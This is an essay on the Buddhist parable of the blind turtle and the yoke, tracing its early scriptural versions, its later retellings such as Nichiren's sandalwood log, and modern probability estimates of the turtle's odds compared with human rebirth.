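# The Blind Turtle and the Yoke: A Buddhist Parable of Tiny Probability

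## The parable in the earliest Buddhist texts

The parable of the blind turtle and the yoke is a Buddhist image of extreme rarity. A man throws a yoke, the wooden bar that harnesses oxen to a cart or plough, into the ocean. The yoke has one hole, and a blind turtle in the same ocean surfaces once every hundred years. The Buddha asks his monks whether the turtle would ever put its neck through the hole, then uses their answer to explain how hard it is to be born human. Jain and Brahmanical writers also used the image, as Allon notes in *A Gāndhārī Version of the Simile of the Turtle and the Hole* (2007).

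Several early versions of the parable survive. Two are short discourses in Pali, the language of the Theravāda Buddhist scriptures. They are the first and second yoke discourses, numbered 56.47 and 56.48 in the Saṃyutta Nikāya, the "Connected Discourses". The parable also appears in a longer Pali discourse, Majjhima Nikāya 129, and in versions in Chinese and in Gandhari, an old language of the Indian north-west. All of them have the turtle, the single hole and the long wait between rises. But the Buddha's comparison is not the same in all of them, which matters to anyone who wants to calculate a probability from the image.

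### Rebirth and the value of a human life

Saṃsāra is the round of birth, death and rebirth, and early Buddhist texts describe it as having no discoverable beginning. 香光莊嚴's *輪迴無始* (2009) gives a Chinese translation of a discourse in which the Buddha imagines a man who cuts all the grass, twigs and leaves of the continent into pieces four fingers long, then lays them aside one by one, counting "my mother", "my mother's mother" and so on. The man would run out of pieces before he had counted all his mothers. 內觀雜誌's *《雜阿含經》〈無始相應〉對讀* (2015) includes a discourse in which the Buddha tells forty monks that they have shed more blood in past lives than there is water in the four great oceans. A wait of many thousands of years is ordinary on this scale.

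Karma, or intentional action, shapes where a being is reborn. Good conduct leads towards human or heavenly birth, and bad conduct towards the lower realms, which are hell, the animal world and the world of hungry ghosts. *Health and Wealth*, from Ancient Buddhist Texts, translates a Sanskrit passage in which the Buddha tells his attendant Ānanda that habitual killing leads to any of these three realms, and that even a little killing brings a short life when the killer is next born human. Every stay in hell ends when the result of the evil deed is used up.

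Buddhists consider human birth the best state for seeking liberation from the cycle of rebirth, because a human can hear the Buddha's teaching and has the opportunity to act on it. A being who falls into the lower realms loses that opportunity for as long as it remains there, so the length of its stay is very important.

### Two discourses, two comparisons

In the first yoke discourse, the man throws the yoke into the great ocean. In Bodhi's (2000) translation, *Yoke with a Hole (1)*, the monks reply that the turtle would succeed "only after a very long time", if at all. The Buddha answers that the turtle would do it sooner than a fool who has once gone to the lower realms would become human again. Majjhima Nikāya 129 defines a fool in moral terms, as someone who thinks bad thoughts, speaks bad words and does bad deeds.

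The Buddha compares how long the turtle takes to meet the hole with how long a fool, once in the lower realms, takes to be born human again. He says the turtle's wait is shorter. The Pali adverb is *khippataraṃ*, which Sasanarakkha's *paṭhamachiggaḷayugasutta*, a word-by-word analysis of the discourse, translates as "even faster". The Pali sentence has no verb for what the fool does, so translators put "regain" in brackets, but the comparison of speed is clear enough. The Buddha doesn't say how long either wait is, what share of all beings are human, or how long a person who dies after a decent life must wait to be human again.

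The Buddha explains the fool's long wait by saying that beings in the lower realms do no good. There is no righteous conduct or meritorious activity there, only "mutual devouring, the devouring of the weak". He leaves his listeners to work out how this lengthens the wait, and the link is karma. Human birth results from good action, so a being in a place where nobody does any good builds up no good karma that could lead to one. The turtle is better off in one respect, since it gets a new chance every century whatever it did before. The Buddha adds that these beings live as they do because they have not seen the four noble truths, the core of his teaching on suffering and its end.

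In the second yoke discourse, the whole earth has become a single sheet of water, and the winds of the four quarters push the yoke back and forth across it. The Buddha asks the monks the same question, but they answer differently. In Dhamma.gift's *Yoke with a Hole (2)*, which reproduces Bodhi's translation, they say that it would be "by chance" that the turtle put its neck through the hole. The Buddha replies that it is likewise by chance that one obtains the human state, that a Tathāgata (a title of the Buddha) arises, and that the Tathāgata's teaching shines in the world.

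In the second yoke discourse, the Buddha describes the turtle's success and the three other events in the same terms, without using "sooner" or saying which is rarest. Nor does he multiply the chances of the three events together and compare the product with the turtle's chance. According to a popular summary of the parable, the turtle is likelier to find the hole than a being is to gain human birth. That is a fair paraphrase of the first yoke discourse if the being is understood to be a fool who has already fallen. Tan's *Kummôpama Sutta* makes this clear by listing the first discourse as being about how rarely a hell-being returns to human life. The popular summary is wrong about the second discourse.

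### The fool who comes back

Majjhima Nikāya 129 repeats the "sooner" comparison nearly word for word, adds the four winds, and puts it in the middle of a long account of what happens to fools after death. Tan (2003), in *Bāla Paṇḍita Sutta*, credits this discourse, which includes memorable descriptions of torture, with a profound influence on Asian ideas of heaven and hell. A fool who lived for the pleasures of taste may be reborn as a grass-eater, a dung-eater, or a creature that spends its life in darkness, in water or in filth. The Buddha names turtles among the water animals, so the turtle of the parable is itself in one of the lower realms.

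The surrounding comparisons help show how the Buddha means this one. Asked for a simile for the pain of hell, he describes a man whom the king's servants strike with a hundred spears in the morning, a hundred at noon and a hundred in the evening. The Buddha then picks up a stone the size of his hand and asks whether it or the Himalaya is larger. The pain of three hundred spears, he says, is as small beside the pain of hell as the stone is beside the mountain. Each time he takes something his listeners already find extreme and puts the fool's case far beyond it. He does the same with the turtle, and probably did not have in mind a definite length for its wait or a definite amount by which the fool's wait exceeds it.

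The discourse also describes what happens to the fool who does return, which the first yoke discourse does not. In Dhamma.gift's *Bālapaṇḍitasutta*, he is reborn into a family of outcasts, hunters, bamboo-workers, cartwrights or scavengers, with barely enough to eat. He is ugly and sickly, perhaps blind or lame. Then he misbehaves again and goes back to hell. The Buddha says that a gambler who loses his child, his wife, all his property and his own freedom on his first unlucky throw has suffered a negligible loss compared with the fool's. A note from the Pali commentary explains that misconduct sends the fool to hell, and what is left over of the same karma puts him in a low family when he gets out.

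So being born human does not save anyone by itself. Someone can wait longer than the turtle, be born human and waste that life. This fits the second yoke discourse, where the Buddha counts human birth as only one of three things a person needs, along with a Buddha in the world and a teaching that people can still hear.

The hundred-year interval is not the same in every manuscript. Allon records that two Sinhalese manuscripts of Majjhima Nikāya 129 have a longer phrase, in which the turtle comes up after a hundred, a thousand, a hundred thousand years. A copyist or reciter seems to have added the larger numbers for effect. This is a small variant, but a calculation that assumes the turtle surfaces once a century relies on the majority reading.

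### A manuscript from Gandhara

Allon studied a version of the parable on a bark scroll from the Senior collection, a group of Buddhist manuscripts in the Kharoṣṭhī script from the second or third century CE. The discourse containing the parable is the third of six on the scroll. It has no title, but index scrolls in the same collection refer to it by the words "yoke with a single hole".

The Gandhari discourse is close to the second yoke discourse in Pali. In both, the earth is one mass of water, the four winds blow, and the Buddha speaks of a Tathāgata, his teaching and human birth, though human birth comes last in the Gandhari list and first in the Pali. The parable itself differs mostly in wording. For example, the turtle comes up "once each time" a century passes in the Pali and "over and over" in the Gandhari.

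One difference between the Pali and Gandhari versions affects the meaning. The Pali monks say only that the turtle would succeed by chance, but the Gandhari monks add that this would be "very rare indeed" (*sudurlabha* in Sanskrit) and finish by saying that the turtle would put the yoke on its neck, "or he may not put it on". Allon finds it a little strange for a turtle to put a yoke on, and suggests that the verb form may mean that the turtle would find itself caught at the neck.

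The Gandhari scribe's word for the hole is *tarmao*, which Allon derives from the Sanskrit *tardman*. This very old word appears in the Atharvaveda, one of the Vedic collections, in a blessing for a bride that mentions the hole in a yoke. Later Sanskrit commentators felt they had to explain it with the ordinary word *chidra*. Allon found *tardman* in no other Buddhist text. The Pali yoke discourses use a different word, *chiggaḷa*, which seems to come from outside the Indo-Aryan family.

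People in Gandhara may still have used *tardman* for the hole in a yoke when the scribe was writing, or the word may be left over from a much earlier time, when someone first put the discourse into Gandhari from another Indian dialect. We cannot decide between these explanations from the manuscript alone, and Allon does not conclude that the Gandhari version must be especially ancient. The manuscript does show that by the second or third century the parable was circulating far from the home of the Pali texts, in local vocabulary and with its structure intact.

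### Ānanda's answer

The Chinese version is number 406 in the Saṃyukta Āgama, a fifth-century translation of an Indian collection that corresponds to the Pali Saṃyutta Nikāya. Anālayo (2011), in *Right View*, thinks that this collection and a companion one probably come from the Sarvāstivāda and Mūlasarvāstivāda, schools that passed down their texts separately from the Theravāda. The parable appears in both lines, which suggests that it is older than either collection, although one school could have borrowed it from another.

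Allon judges Saṃyukta Āgama 406 to be closest to the first yoke discourse, because both use the turtle only to illustrate the rarity of human birth. Its scenery, however, is more like the second's. An ocean covers the great earth, and the turtle, which lives for an immeasurable aeon, pokes its head out once every hundred years. A piece of wood with one hole in it, rather than a yoke, drifts on the waves.

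The exchange that follows has no counterpart in Pali. The Buddha asks whether the turtle would meet the hole. Ānanda says that it could not, because when the turtle gets to the east of the ocean, the wind may have taken the wood to the west, south, or north, and as the two move around the ocean they will certainly not meet. The Buddha replies that although the turtle and the wood may miss each other, "perhaps they may also meet each other".

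A modern reader will probably think the Buddha is correcting Ānanda. Ānanda has shown that the turtle and the yoke may always be in different places, but he is wrong to conclude from this that they must be. On this reading, the Buddha is pointing out that a very improbable event is still possible. The reading is attractive and fits the comparison with human birth, since the Buddha can hardly be telling his monks that a human birth is impossible.

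Allon is more cautious. The wording "seems odd" to him, unless the Buddha is merely confirming that the two may or may not meet. He also notes that the reply resembles the end of the monks' answer in Gandhari, where the turtle may or may not put its neck in the yoke. If the two phrases are related, "perhaps they will, perhaps they won't" may have been a stock ending to the parable in some lines of transmission, spoken by the Buddha in the Chinese text and by the monks in the Gandhari. That would weaken the case for reading the exchange as a lesson about probability. The evidence is only two sentences in two languages, so it is possible but uncertain that the exchange is a correction.

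### Two disputed words

The turtle may not be fully blind. The Pali adjective *kāṇa* can mean blind in one eye or in both, and the old Pali commentators allowed either sense. Bodhi and Allon write "blind", as does the Chinese translator of Saṃyukta Āgama 406. Sasanarakkha has "blind in one eye", and Buddhanussati's *A Yoke With a Hole (1st)* has a "one-eyed turtle". A turtle with one good eye could in principle see the yoke and swim to it, so full blindness makes it clearer that they would meet only by chance. But in none of the versions does the turtle look for the yoke, and the monks never mention its eyes when they explain why it would fail. Most of the improbability comes from the size of the ocean and the century between the turtle's rises to the surface.

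The translation of *adhicca* matters more. The monks use the word for the turtle's success in the second yoke discourse, and the Buddha then applies it to human birth. Bodhi and Allon both translate it "by chance", while *The Hole* has "a sheer coincidence" and Pariyatti's *The Second Simile of the Turtle* has "quite unlikely". "Unlikely" describes how often such events happen, whereas "coincidence" describes how an event came about, with nothing aimed at producing it. A rare event can have a regular cause, as an eclipse does, and a coincidence need not be rare.

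Taken literally, "by chance" would also contradict the Buddha's own teaching that karma brings about human birth. In a note to his translation, Bodhi calls the statement "rhetorical rather than philosophical in intent". He writes that, in Buddhist doctrine, all three events come about through precise causes and conditions.

The neighbouring discourse supports him, because there the Buddha attributes the fool's long wait to a cause, the absence of good conduct. The Gandhari version also offers some support. Somebody who handed the text down thought it natural to put "very rare" beside "by chance", and Allon classes the two as near synonyms. This suggests that one early community understood the word to mean rarity rather than causelessness, though it does not prove that the Pali word never meant more. Still, "by chance" in the second yoke discourse is best read as "you could not have counted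 on this", and one adverb is too little evidence that the discourse teaches a theory of random rebirth.

### What the monks are to do

Both yoke discourses end with the Buddha telling the monks to make an effort to understand the four noble truths. These are that there is suffering, from birth and ageing to not getting what one wants; that it comes from craving, which leads to renewed existence; that it ends when craving ends; and that the eightfold path, a training in view, conduct and concentration, leads to its end. Translators differ on what kind of effort the Buddha means. Bodhi translates the instruction as "an exertion should be made to understand", *The Hole* refers to a duty of contemplation, and in Buddhanussati's version the monks should practise meditation.

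Both discourses end with a call to understand the truths. This is a formula that closes discourse after discourse in their chapter on the truths, *Saṁyutta Nikāya 56*, whatever simile comes before it. In Majjhima Nikāya 129, the turtle passage lacks the formula and leads straight to the fool's miserable return. An editor may have added the call to fit the parable into the chapter, but if so, this happened early, because the Gandhari and Chinese versions also bring in the four truths.

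The two discourses also give different grounds for the formula. In the first yoke discourse, beings in the lower realms prey on each other because they have not seen the truths, and anyone who falls among them will take a very long time to get out, so the monks should see the truths now. The second starts from three unlikely things that have already happened: the monks are human, a Tathāgata has arisen, and his teaching shines in the world. The commentators, whom Bodhi cites in his notes to the chapter, give a reason for the effort that would fit either discourse. The round of existence keeps growing for those who have not penetrated the truths and stops growing for those who have, so the monk should exert himself with the thought, "Let the round not increase for us."

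## How later traditions retold and used the parable

Later writers kept the turtle and the hole but changed much of the rest. Some replaced human birth with another rare event, such as the appearance of a Buddha. Others made the turtle's task harder or gave each part of the scene its own symbolic meaning. Writers also used the parable for different purposes, such as persuading listeners to consent to a daughter's ordination or to chant a sutra's title.

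### From a nun's verse to a stock line

The Therīgāthā is a Pali collection of verses by early Buddhist nuns. In the poem of Sumedhā, a princess refuses to marry a king because she wants to become a nun. In verse 500, she tells him to "remember" the turtle, the hole in the yoke and the putting on of the yoke as a comparison for gaining human birth. She doesn't tell the story, so she must expect him to know it. The comparison is one of her arguments for giving up sensual pleasure.

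Norman first translated the verse as placing the turtle in the sea "in former times". Allon prefers a reading based on Norman's later comments, in which the turtle is in the eastern ocean and the yoke floats in from the west. The turtle and yoke then start at opposite ends of the sea, much as Ānanda imagines them in Saṃyukta Āgama 406.

Mātṛceṭa, an Indian poet of the second or third century, served Śiva before he converted to Buddhism. His hymn of a hundred and fifty verses opens with praise of the Buddha. In the fifth verse he says that his gaining a human life together with the good teaching, "the great festival", was as likely as a turtle putting its neck through the hole in a yoke on the ocean. Unebe's *讃仏乗の人々* also prints the next verse, where Mātṛceṭa asks how he could fail to make good use of his voice when impermanence pursues it and karma puts it in doubt. He calls the danger *karmacchidra*,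 "the gaps of karma", perhaps deliberately repeating *chidra*, the word he has just used for the hole in the yoke.

Mātṛceṭa's situation is the reverse of the fool's in the first yoke discourse. He has already gained a human birth, like the turtle with its neck through the hole, and he chooses to use it to praise the Buddha.

The Sanskrit line he used for the turtle is a single long compound of the words for great ocean, yoke, hole, turtle, neck, insertion and likeness. Śāntideva, an Indian Buddhist active around 700, repeated it exactly in verse 4.20 of the *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, his poem on the path of those who seek awakening for the sake of all beings. Kapstein (2014), in *Query*, points out the same compound in Prajñākaramati's commentary on an earlier verse of that poem. The line leaves out the turtle's blindness, the wind and the interval of a hundred years. Readers who knew the story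 could supply all three, but the line alone doesn't show how often the turtle gets a chance.

A Hindu version in the *Yogavāsiṣṭha*, a philosophical poem, uses nearly the same compound. In Allon's translation, a person "becomes discerning at the end of many births", like the turtle inserting its neck into the yoke on the agitated ocean. Here the births correspond to the turtle's many attempts, and the rare success is discernment rather than human birth. Narahari copied the verse word for word into his *Bodhasāra* in the eighteenth century. Jain authors used the image in Sanskrit and Prakrit, and they too wrote of a hole in a yoke, using the ordinary words for it. Norman and Upadhye each published Jain examples in 1972.

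### When the rare event is a Buddha

In the Lotus Sutra, a scripture of Mahāyāna Buddhism, two princes want their parents to visit the Buddha of their age and to let them become monks. They argue that a Buddha appears as rarely as a fig tree flowers or a turtle's neck enters the hole of a yoke on the great ocean. The princes use the turtle to make their parents hurry, since they could still miss the Buddha. Telling them that human birth is rare would have little point, because they are already human.

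Kumārajīva, who translated the sutra into Chinese in 406, wrote of a one-eyed turtle meeting the hole in a floating log. The Sanskrit sentence has a yoke instead of a log and doesn't mention the turtle's eyes. Modern summaries sometimes add details. Tricycle's *Nichiren's One-Eyed Turtle* describes the passage as being about a sandalwood log with a hollow just the right size to shelter the turtle. The sandalwood and the fitted hollow aren't in Kumārajīva's line, but both appear in the version that the Japanese monk Nichiren told more than eight hundred years later.

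### Four yokes, one on top of another

The Pali commentary on the second yoke discourse combines its three rare events, and a fourth, in a single picture, which the commentator credits to Mahāsīva, an elder of Sri Lanka. Son Tu (2023), in *Atthakatha anthology*, gives the Pali with an English translation. Mahāsīva builds the picture in four steps:

1. A man standing on the eastern rim of the world throws in a yoke. For the blind turtle to put its neck through the hole is like gaining a human birth.
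2. A man on the southern rim throws in a second yoke, which drifts about until it reaches the first and climbs on top of it, hole over hole. For the neck to go through this hole as well is like the arising of a Tathāgata.
3. A third yoke comes from the western rim and settles on the other two in the same way. This is like someone explaining the Tathāgata's teaching.
4. A fourth comes from the northern rim and settles on the other three. This is like penetrating the four truths, which Mahāsīva considers by far the rarest of all.

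Each extra yoke lowers the chance because the turtle now needs everything it needed before and one thing more. If A is the neck entering the first hole and B is the second yoke lying correctly on top, then

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

The last factor can't be greater than 1, and it is less than 1 unless the second yoke is certain to be in place. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the neck meets the first hole on one rise in a million, and the second yoke is correctly in place on one in a thousand of those rises. The turtle then gets through both holes on one rise in a billion. A third and a fourth yoke each multiply the chance by another fraction.

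This holds even when the events depend on each other, as long as each chance is calculated given the events before it. The events in the Buddhist case clearly do, because nobody can explain a Tathāgata's teaching unless a Tathāgata has arisen. The teaching is far more likely in a world that has had a Buddha than in a world picked at random, so estimating the two chances separately and multiplying them would give too small a number.

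Mahāsīva adds to the discourse by ranking the events and making the monks' work on the four truths the last and least likely yoke. This last yoke fits the parable poorly, because understanding the truths is supposed to come from effort, while the turtle can do nothing to bring the yokes together.

The commentator also says that the turtle can succeed only if the yoke does not rot, the sea does not dry up and the turtle does not die. Even then, the meeting would come about *yadicchāvasena*. Son Tu translates this as "as wish", but the related Sanskrit word *yadṛcchā* ordinarily means accident, which fits the scene better because nobody in it is wishing for anything. If that is the meaning here, the commentator took *adhicca*, the monks' word for the turtle's success, to mean that the event happens by chance as well as rarely. But he was explaining what the monks say about a turtle, which does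 not commit him to the view that human birth has no cause.

Modern Theravāda teachers use the discourse to encourage meditators. Pariyatti's *Dutiyachiggaḷayugasuttaṃ*, a lesson for Pali students, mentions that S. N. Goenka refers to the discourse in his long meditation courses, and ends with the hope that readers will "work with full zeal" for their own wellbeing and that of others. The lesson also calls the availability of the Buddha's teaching "even rarer" than the turtle's success, which is closer to Mahāsīva's ranking than to the discourse itself.

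### Śāntideva's verse and its Tibetan readers

Śāntideva uses the turtle in an argument about karma. BW Monastery's *The sea turtle to put its neck into a yoke* prints the turtle verse (4.20) with the one that follows it, in which Śāntideva reasons that a single moment of wrongdoing can bring an aeon in the worst hell, so someone who has accumulated wrongs since beginningless time can hardly expect a happy rebirth. On this view, human birth is rare because almost everybody has a vast amount of bad karma.

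Tsadra's *Bodhicaryāvatāra · Verse 4.20* gathers Tibetan commentaries on the verse. Sazang Mati (1294–1376) allows that the turtle's success is "hypothetically possible" but very unlikely, because the ocean is vast, there is only one yoke with a single hole, and the wind keeps moving it. Kunzang Palden (1862–1943) adds that the yoke has no mind and the turtle is blind, so neither can look for the other.

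Śāntideva wrote that human birth is as hard to get as it is for the turtle to put its neck through the yoke. Gyaltsap Je (1364–1432) and Kunzang Palden say human birth is much harder to get than that. Their reading brings the verse closer to the first yoke discourse, although there the Buddha was speaking only of the fallen fool.

Minyak Kunzang Sönam (1823–1905) gives a reason for applying the comparison to nearly everyone. He quotes the Indian philosopher Āryadeva, who held that most people cling to what is bad and that most ordinary beings therefore go to the lower realms. If Āryadeva is right, most people can expect the fool's long wait. But this is a claim about how people behave and what karma brings them as a result, and the parable is no evidence for it. A reader who thinks most people are fairly decent could accept the first yoke discourse and still reject the wider conclusion.

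Kunzang Sönam also quotes an older sutra passage about the turtle, from an anthology he attributes to the philosopher Nāgārjuna. The monks answer that the turtle would be lucky to put its neck through the hole, and in Duckworth's English translation they finish with "Nearly impossible". The Tibetan wording is less definite, meaning that the neck may or may not go in. This is a third example, after the Gandhari and Chinese ones, which strengthens the case that the phrase was a stock ending rather than a lesson about probability.

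In these commentaries, Gyaltsap Je and Kunzang Sönam tell readers to work at virtue now, while they have the freedom to do it. Kunzang Sönam adds an example from another sutra, in which someone has to throw a mustard seed so that an upright needle pierces it.

Kretschmar's *Bodhisattvacharyavatara* presents a Tibetan reading in which the parts of the scene have separate meanings. The ocean is the suffering of the three lower realms, which is just as vast and deep. The turtle is blind because beings in those realms can't tell what to accept from what to reject. The hole is small because the chance of rebirth as a human or a god is small. The wind that tosses the yoke is the good and bad karma on which beings depend. The hundred years between the turtle's rises to the surface fit less well, and the commentator says only that liberation is even rarer than those rises.

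If the wind is karma, the turtle's meeting with the yoke has a cause, although the turtle can't foresee it, and this resolves the difficulty about "by chance". But the commentator has read this meaning into the scene, since the wind in the early discourses only moves the yoke.

He then recommends thinking about numbers. There are many more insects than humans, and many more creatures in the sea. Few humans follow the Buddha's teaching, and few of those who follow it really practise.

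A head count of this kind measures the share of living beings that are human at one moment, not how long an insect must wait to become human. The wait also depends on how long each kind of life lasts and what usually comes after it, so two worlds with the same share of humans could have very different waits. A being that dies after a few weeks as an insect gets many more rebirths in a century than one that spends an aeon in hell.

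### The blind turtle in Chinese

Chinese has a four-character phrase for the parable, 盲龟浮木 (盲龜浮木 in traditional script), which means "blind turtle, floating wood". The four characters already appear together in the fifth-century text of Saṃyukta Āgama 406, in the Buddha's reply to Ānanda.

Yijing (635–713), a Chinese monk who translated Mātṛceṭa's hymn, wrote that a "blind turtle" (盲龜) met the hole, although the turtle in the Sanskrit verse is not blind. He evidently took the blindness for granted. By the late twentieth century, the full phrase 盲亀浮木 ("blind turtle, floating wood") could serve as a technical label. Unebe, writing in Japanese, sorts the sutra passages on the difficulty of human birth into those with no simile, those with 盲亀浮木, those with the rare udumbara flower, and those with both.

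The wording still varies. BW Monastery's page reproduces a talk by the Buddhist teacher Jih-Chang under the heading 盲龟入轭孔 ("a blind turtle enters the yoke-hole"). The Chinese translation of Śāntideva's verse that he is explaining mentions only a turtle, but Jih-Chang, like Yijing, makes it blind. He says there is "absolutely no chance" of the turtle coming across the wood, but then describes it surfacing with its neck in the hole, and says that human birth is just as hard to obtain.

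Purelanders' *Verses On Blind Turtle* (2023), a short Chinese poem with an English translation, describes human birth as harder to obtain than the turtle's meeting with the wooden hole. It therefore urges anyone born human to seek rebirth in the Pure Land, the paradise of the Buddha Amitābha. In the early discourses, the Buddha used the same image and then urged his listeners to understand the four truths. The rarity of a human life is a reason not to waste it, but choosing between these two aims requires some other reason.

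### Nichiren's sandalwood log

Nichiren (1222–1282), the founder of a Japanese school devoted to the Lotus Sutra, told a version that makes the turtle's task much harder in a letter of 1279. In *The One-eyed Turtle and the Floating Sandalwood Log*, an English translation of the letter on nichiren.info, the turtle lives on the ocean floor, eighty thousand *yojanas* down (a *yojana* is an old Indian measure of several miles). It has no limbs or flippers, its belly is as hot as heated iron, and its shell is as cold as the Snow Mountains.

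Only red sandalwood can cool the belly, so the turtle longs to lie in the hollow of a sandalwood log with its back to the sun. It can surface only once every thousand years. Floating logs are few, and very few of them are sandalwood. If the hollow is too large, the turtle falls in and can't warm its shell, and if it is too small, the waves wash the turtle away.

Even when the right log appears, the turtle's one eye makes it see the log drifting east when it is drifting west. It confuses north and south in the same way, so the harder it swims, the farther it gets from the log.

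Nichiren explains nearly every detail of the parable. The turtle's hot belly stands for the hot hells, to which anger leads, and its cold shell for the cold hells, to which greed leads. Its thousand years on the sea floor stand for the time beings spend in the lower realms. Ordinary logs are the other sutras, and the sandalwood log is the Lotus Sutra. The hollow in the log stands for chanting the sutra's title, *Nam-myoho-renge-kyo*. People who take inferior teachings for superior ones are like the turtle when it mistakes west for east. A person who embraces the Lotus Sutra without chanting is like a turtle that finds the sandalwood log but fails to lie in the hollow.

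The early discourses compare the turtle with a fool, or with anyone who is born human. Nichiren instead identifies it with everyone, saying that "all living beings are the one-eyed turtle", according to nichiren.info's *Record of the Orally Transmitted Teachings of Nichiren Daishonin*.

Nichiren also used the parable against his rivals. In the letter, he compares calling on the names of various Buddhas to finding a log of ordinary wood, which can't cool the turtle's belly. He singles out the many followers of Amida, the Japanese name for Amitābha, who chanted that Buddha's name. Centuries before the poem on Purelanders used the turtle to direct people toward Amitābha's paradise, Nichiren used it to argue that devotion to Amitābha wouldn't help them.

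Nichiren varied the interval between the turtle's surfacings. In a letter to the nun Myōhō, which appears in 500 Yojanas' *The Tortoise and the Floating Sandalwood Log*, the turtle surfaces once every three thousand years. He writes that the Lotus Sutra tells of this turtle, but the line in the sutra mentions neither an interval nor sandalwood. If everything else stayed the same, the turtle in the 1279 letter would wait ten times as long as the one that surfaces every century, and the turtle in the letter to Myōhō would wait thirty times as long.

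The faulty eye matters more than the interval. A blind turtle that surfaces at random might hit the log by luck, but Nichiren's turtle tries to reach the log and always swims in the wrong direction, so it "never can approach" it. Taken literally, this makes success impossible rather than rare, yet Nichiren plainly believed that people could find the Lotus Sutra and chant its title. He probably meant the eye as a criticism of religious error, and there is no sensible way to turn it into a probability.

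Modern retellings often follow Nichiren. World Tribune's *The One-Eyed Turtle and the Floating Log* keeps the missing flippers, the sandalwood and the thousand years. In her talk *As Rare as This*, the Zen teacher Goddard combines Nichiren's version with the older one, and the turtle surfaces every hundred years, or every thousand "as Nichiren says". She puts the sea floor 1,200,000 miles down (about 150 times the Earth's diameter), which is Nichiren's eighty thousand *yojanas* at fifteen miles each. She takes the message to be that people have no idea how lucky they are to be human and shouldn't waste time.

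## Modern calculations of the turtle's odds

The early discourses give no size for the yoke's hole or for the ocean, so anyone calculating the turtle's odds has to supply both. The oceanographer Cael did this to compare the turtle's odds with a worm's odds of being reborn as a human, and Ali Binazir, who wrote a dating guide, did it to compare them with the odds of his readers' having been born. Each found a second number surprisingly close to the turtle's, but neither match holds up.

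### The area model

Suppose the yoke floats at one random point in the ocean and the turtle rises at another. Every square metre is equally likely for both, and neither position depends on the other. Then the chance per surfacing is

p = area of hole / area of ocean.

The wind and the turtle's blindness matter here only because they give us reason to think that the yoke's position and the turtle's are unrelated. If p is the chance that the turtle puts its neck through the yoke on any one rise, it needs 1/p rises on average. It rises once a century, so its expected wait is 100/p years.

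The turtle misses on any one rise with probability 1 − p, and it misses N times in a row with probability (1 − p)^N. So

P(at least one success in N tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

The turtle's chance of failing n tries in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. However small p is, this shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the chance of at least one success tends to 1. The expected wait is 1/p tries, but the turtle has only about a 63% chance of succeeding by then, and it needs about 4.6 times as many tries to reach 99%.

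Stone (2006), in *Fuzzy Math*, imagines pouring a magnum of wine into the sea, waiting for it to mix with all the world's water, and refilling the bottle from the sea. A molecule picked at random from the ocean has a chance of about 10⁻²¹ of being one of the original wine molecules. But the bottle holds about 10²⁵ molecules, each a separate try, so it should contain thousands of the original ones.

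The turtle gets far fewer tries, and it would have to keep trying forever for success to become certain. The Pali commentator saw part of this when he required that the turtle not die, the yoke not rot and the sea not dry up. The chance of success on each rise must also not shrink too fast. If the hole silted up so that this chance started at p and halved with every rise, the chance of ever succeeding would be at most p + p/2 + p/4 + ..., which is 2p, even with endless tries.

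The result also depends on the assumption of an even spread. If currents kept the yoke in one half of the ocean and the turtle never left the other, p would be zero. This is close to what Ānanda imagines in Saṃyukta Āgama 406, where the wood may be in the west whenever the turtle is in the east. If both stayed in the same tenth of the ocean, p would be ten times higher. The formula holds as long as at least one of them is evenly spread and their positions are unrelated.

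### Cael's turtle and the worms

The ocean science blog Oceanbites introduces its post *The ocean + a blind turtle + some driftwood = lucky to be human* as a quick "back-of-the-envelope" calculation. Cael wrote it as a graduate student at MIT and Woods Hole. In the version Cael had heard from a friend, the turtle surfaced once every five billion years, but the post uses the hundred-year interval from Majjhima Nikāya 129. Cael took the discourse to mean that the turtle is more likely to come up through the hole on a single rise than a being is to become human at a single rebirth.

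For the turtle, Cael assumed an elliptical hole 16 inches by 8, gave its area as about 400 square inches, and divided that by 360 million km² of ocean to get a probability of about 7.2 × 10⁻¹⁶.

For human rebirth, Cael counted only many-celled creatures because Buddhists often exclude the rest. Nematodes, or roundworms, are so numerous that Cael used them to represent all the non-human ones. Dividing 7.4 billion humans by 10²² nematodes gives 7.4 × 10⁻¹³. The Tibetan commentator who compared humans with insects made only a head count of this kind, but Cael also adjusted for lifespan. A human lives about 67 years and a nematode about three weeks, so there are about 1,150 times as many births per nematode as per human over the same period, and the share of births that are human is smaller by that factor. Cael's final figure was 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁶.

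The two chances differ by about a tenth, and the turtle's is higher, as Cael thought the discourse required. In Oceanbites, Cael calls the metaphor "in fact precise" and the result "a bit miraculous".

But the calculated area of the hole is four times too big, apparently because Cael used the ellipse's full length and width instead of half of each. The correct area is π × 8 × 4, or about 100 square inches. This lowers the chance to about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁶, or one in 5.6 quadrillion (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion). Human rebirth is then the more likely of the two, by a factor of about 3.6.

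Other reasonable assumptions would change the turtle's odds again. Cael treats the neck as a point, but a neck four inches wide fits through only if its centre comes up in roughly the middle third of the hole's area. In the second yoke discourse, water covers the whole earth, and using that area of about 510 million km² lowers the corrected p to about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶.

The calculated probability of human rebirth rises with the human population. Cael wondered what would happen at nine billion people. By Cael's numbers, once the population reaches about 8.2 billion, roughly today's level, human rebirth becomes more likely than the turtle putting its head through the yoke.

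### Comparing waits

A more basic problem is that Cael compares chances per try, while the Buddha, who says "sooner" in both *Saṁyutta Nikāya 56* and *Majjhima Nikāya 129*, compares times. The turtle tries once a century and the nematode once every three weeks. Even if their chances per try were equal, the turtle would wait about 1,700 times as long.

With Cael's chance of 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ per death, a nematode waits about 9 × 10¹³ years to become human. With the corrected hole, the turtle waits about 5.6 × 10¹⁷ years, or about 40 million times the age of the universe. The worm becomes human about 6,000 times sooner, the opposite of what the Buddha says about the fool. Cael's larger hole doesn't change this, because it shortens the turtle's wait only to 1.4 × 10¹⁷ years.

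The nematode's lifespan turns out not to matter. Shorter lives mean more nematode births for every human one, which lowers the chance at each death, but they also bring the next death round faster. The two effects cancel, leaving

expected wait ≈ human lifespan × (number of nematodes / number of humans).

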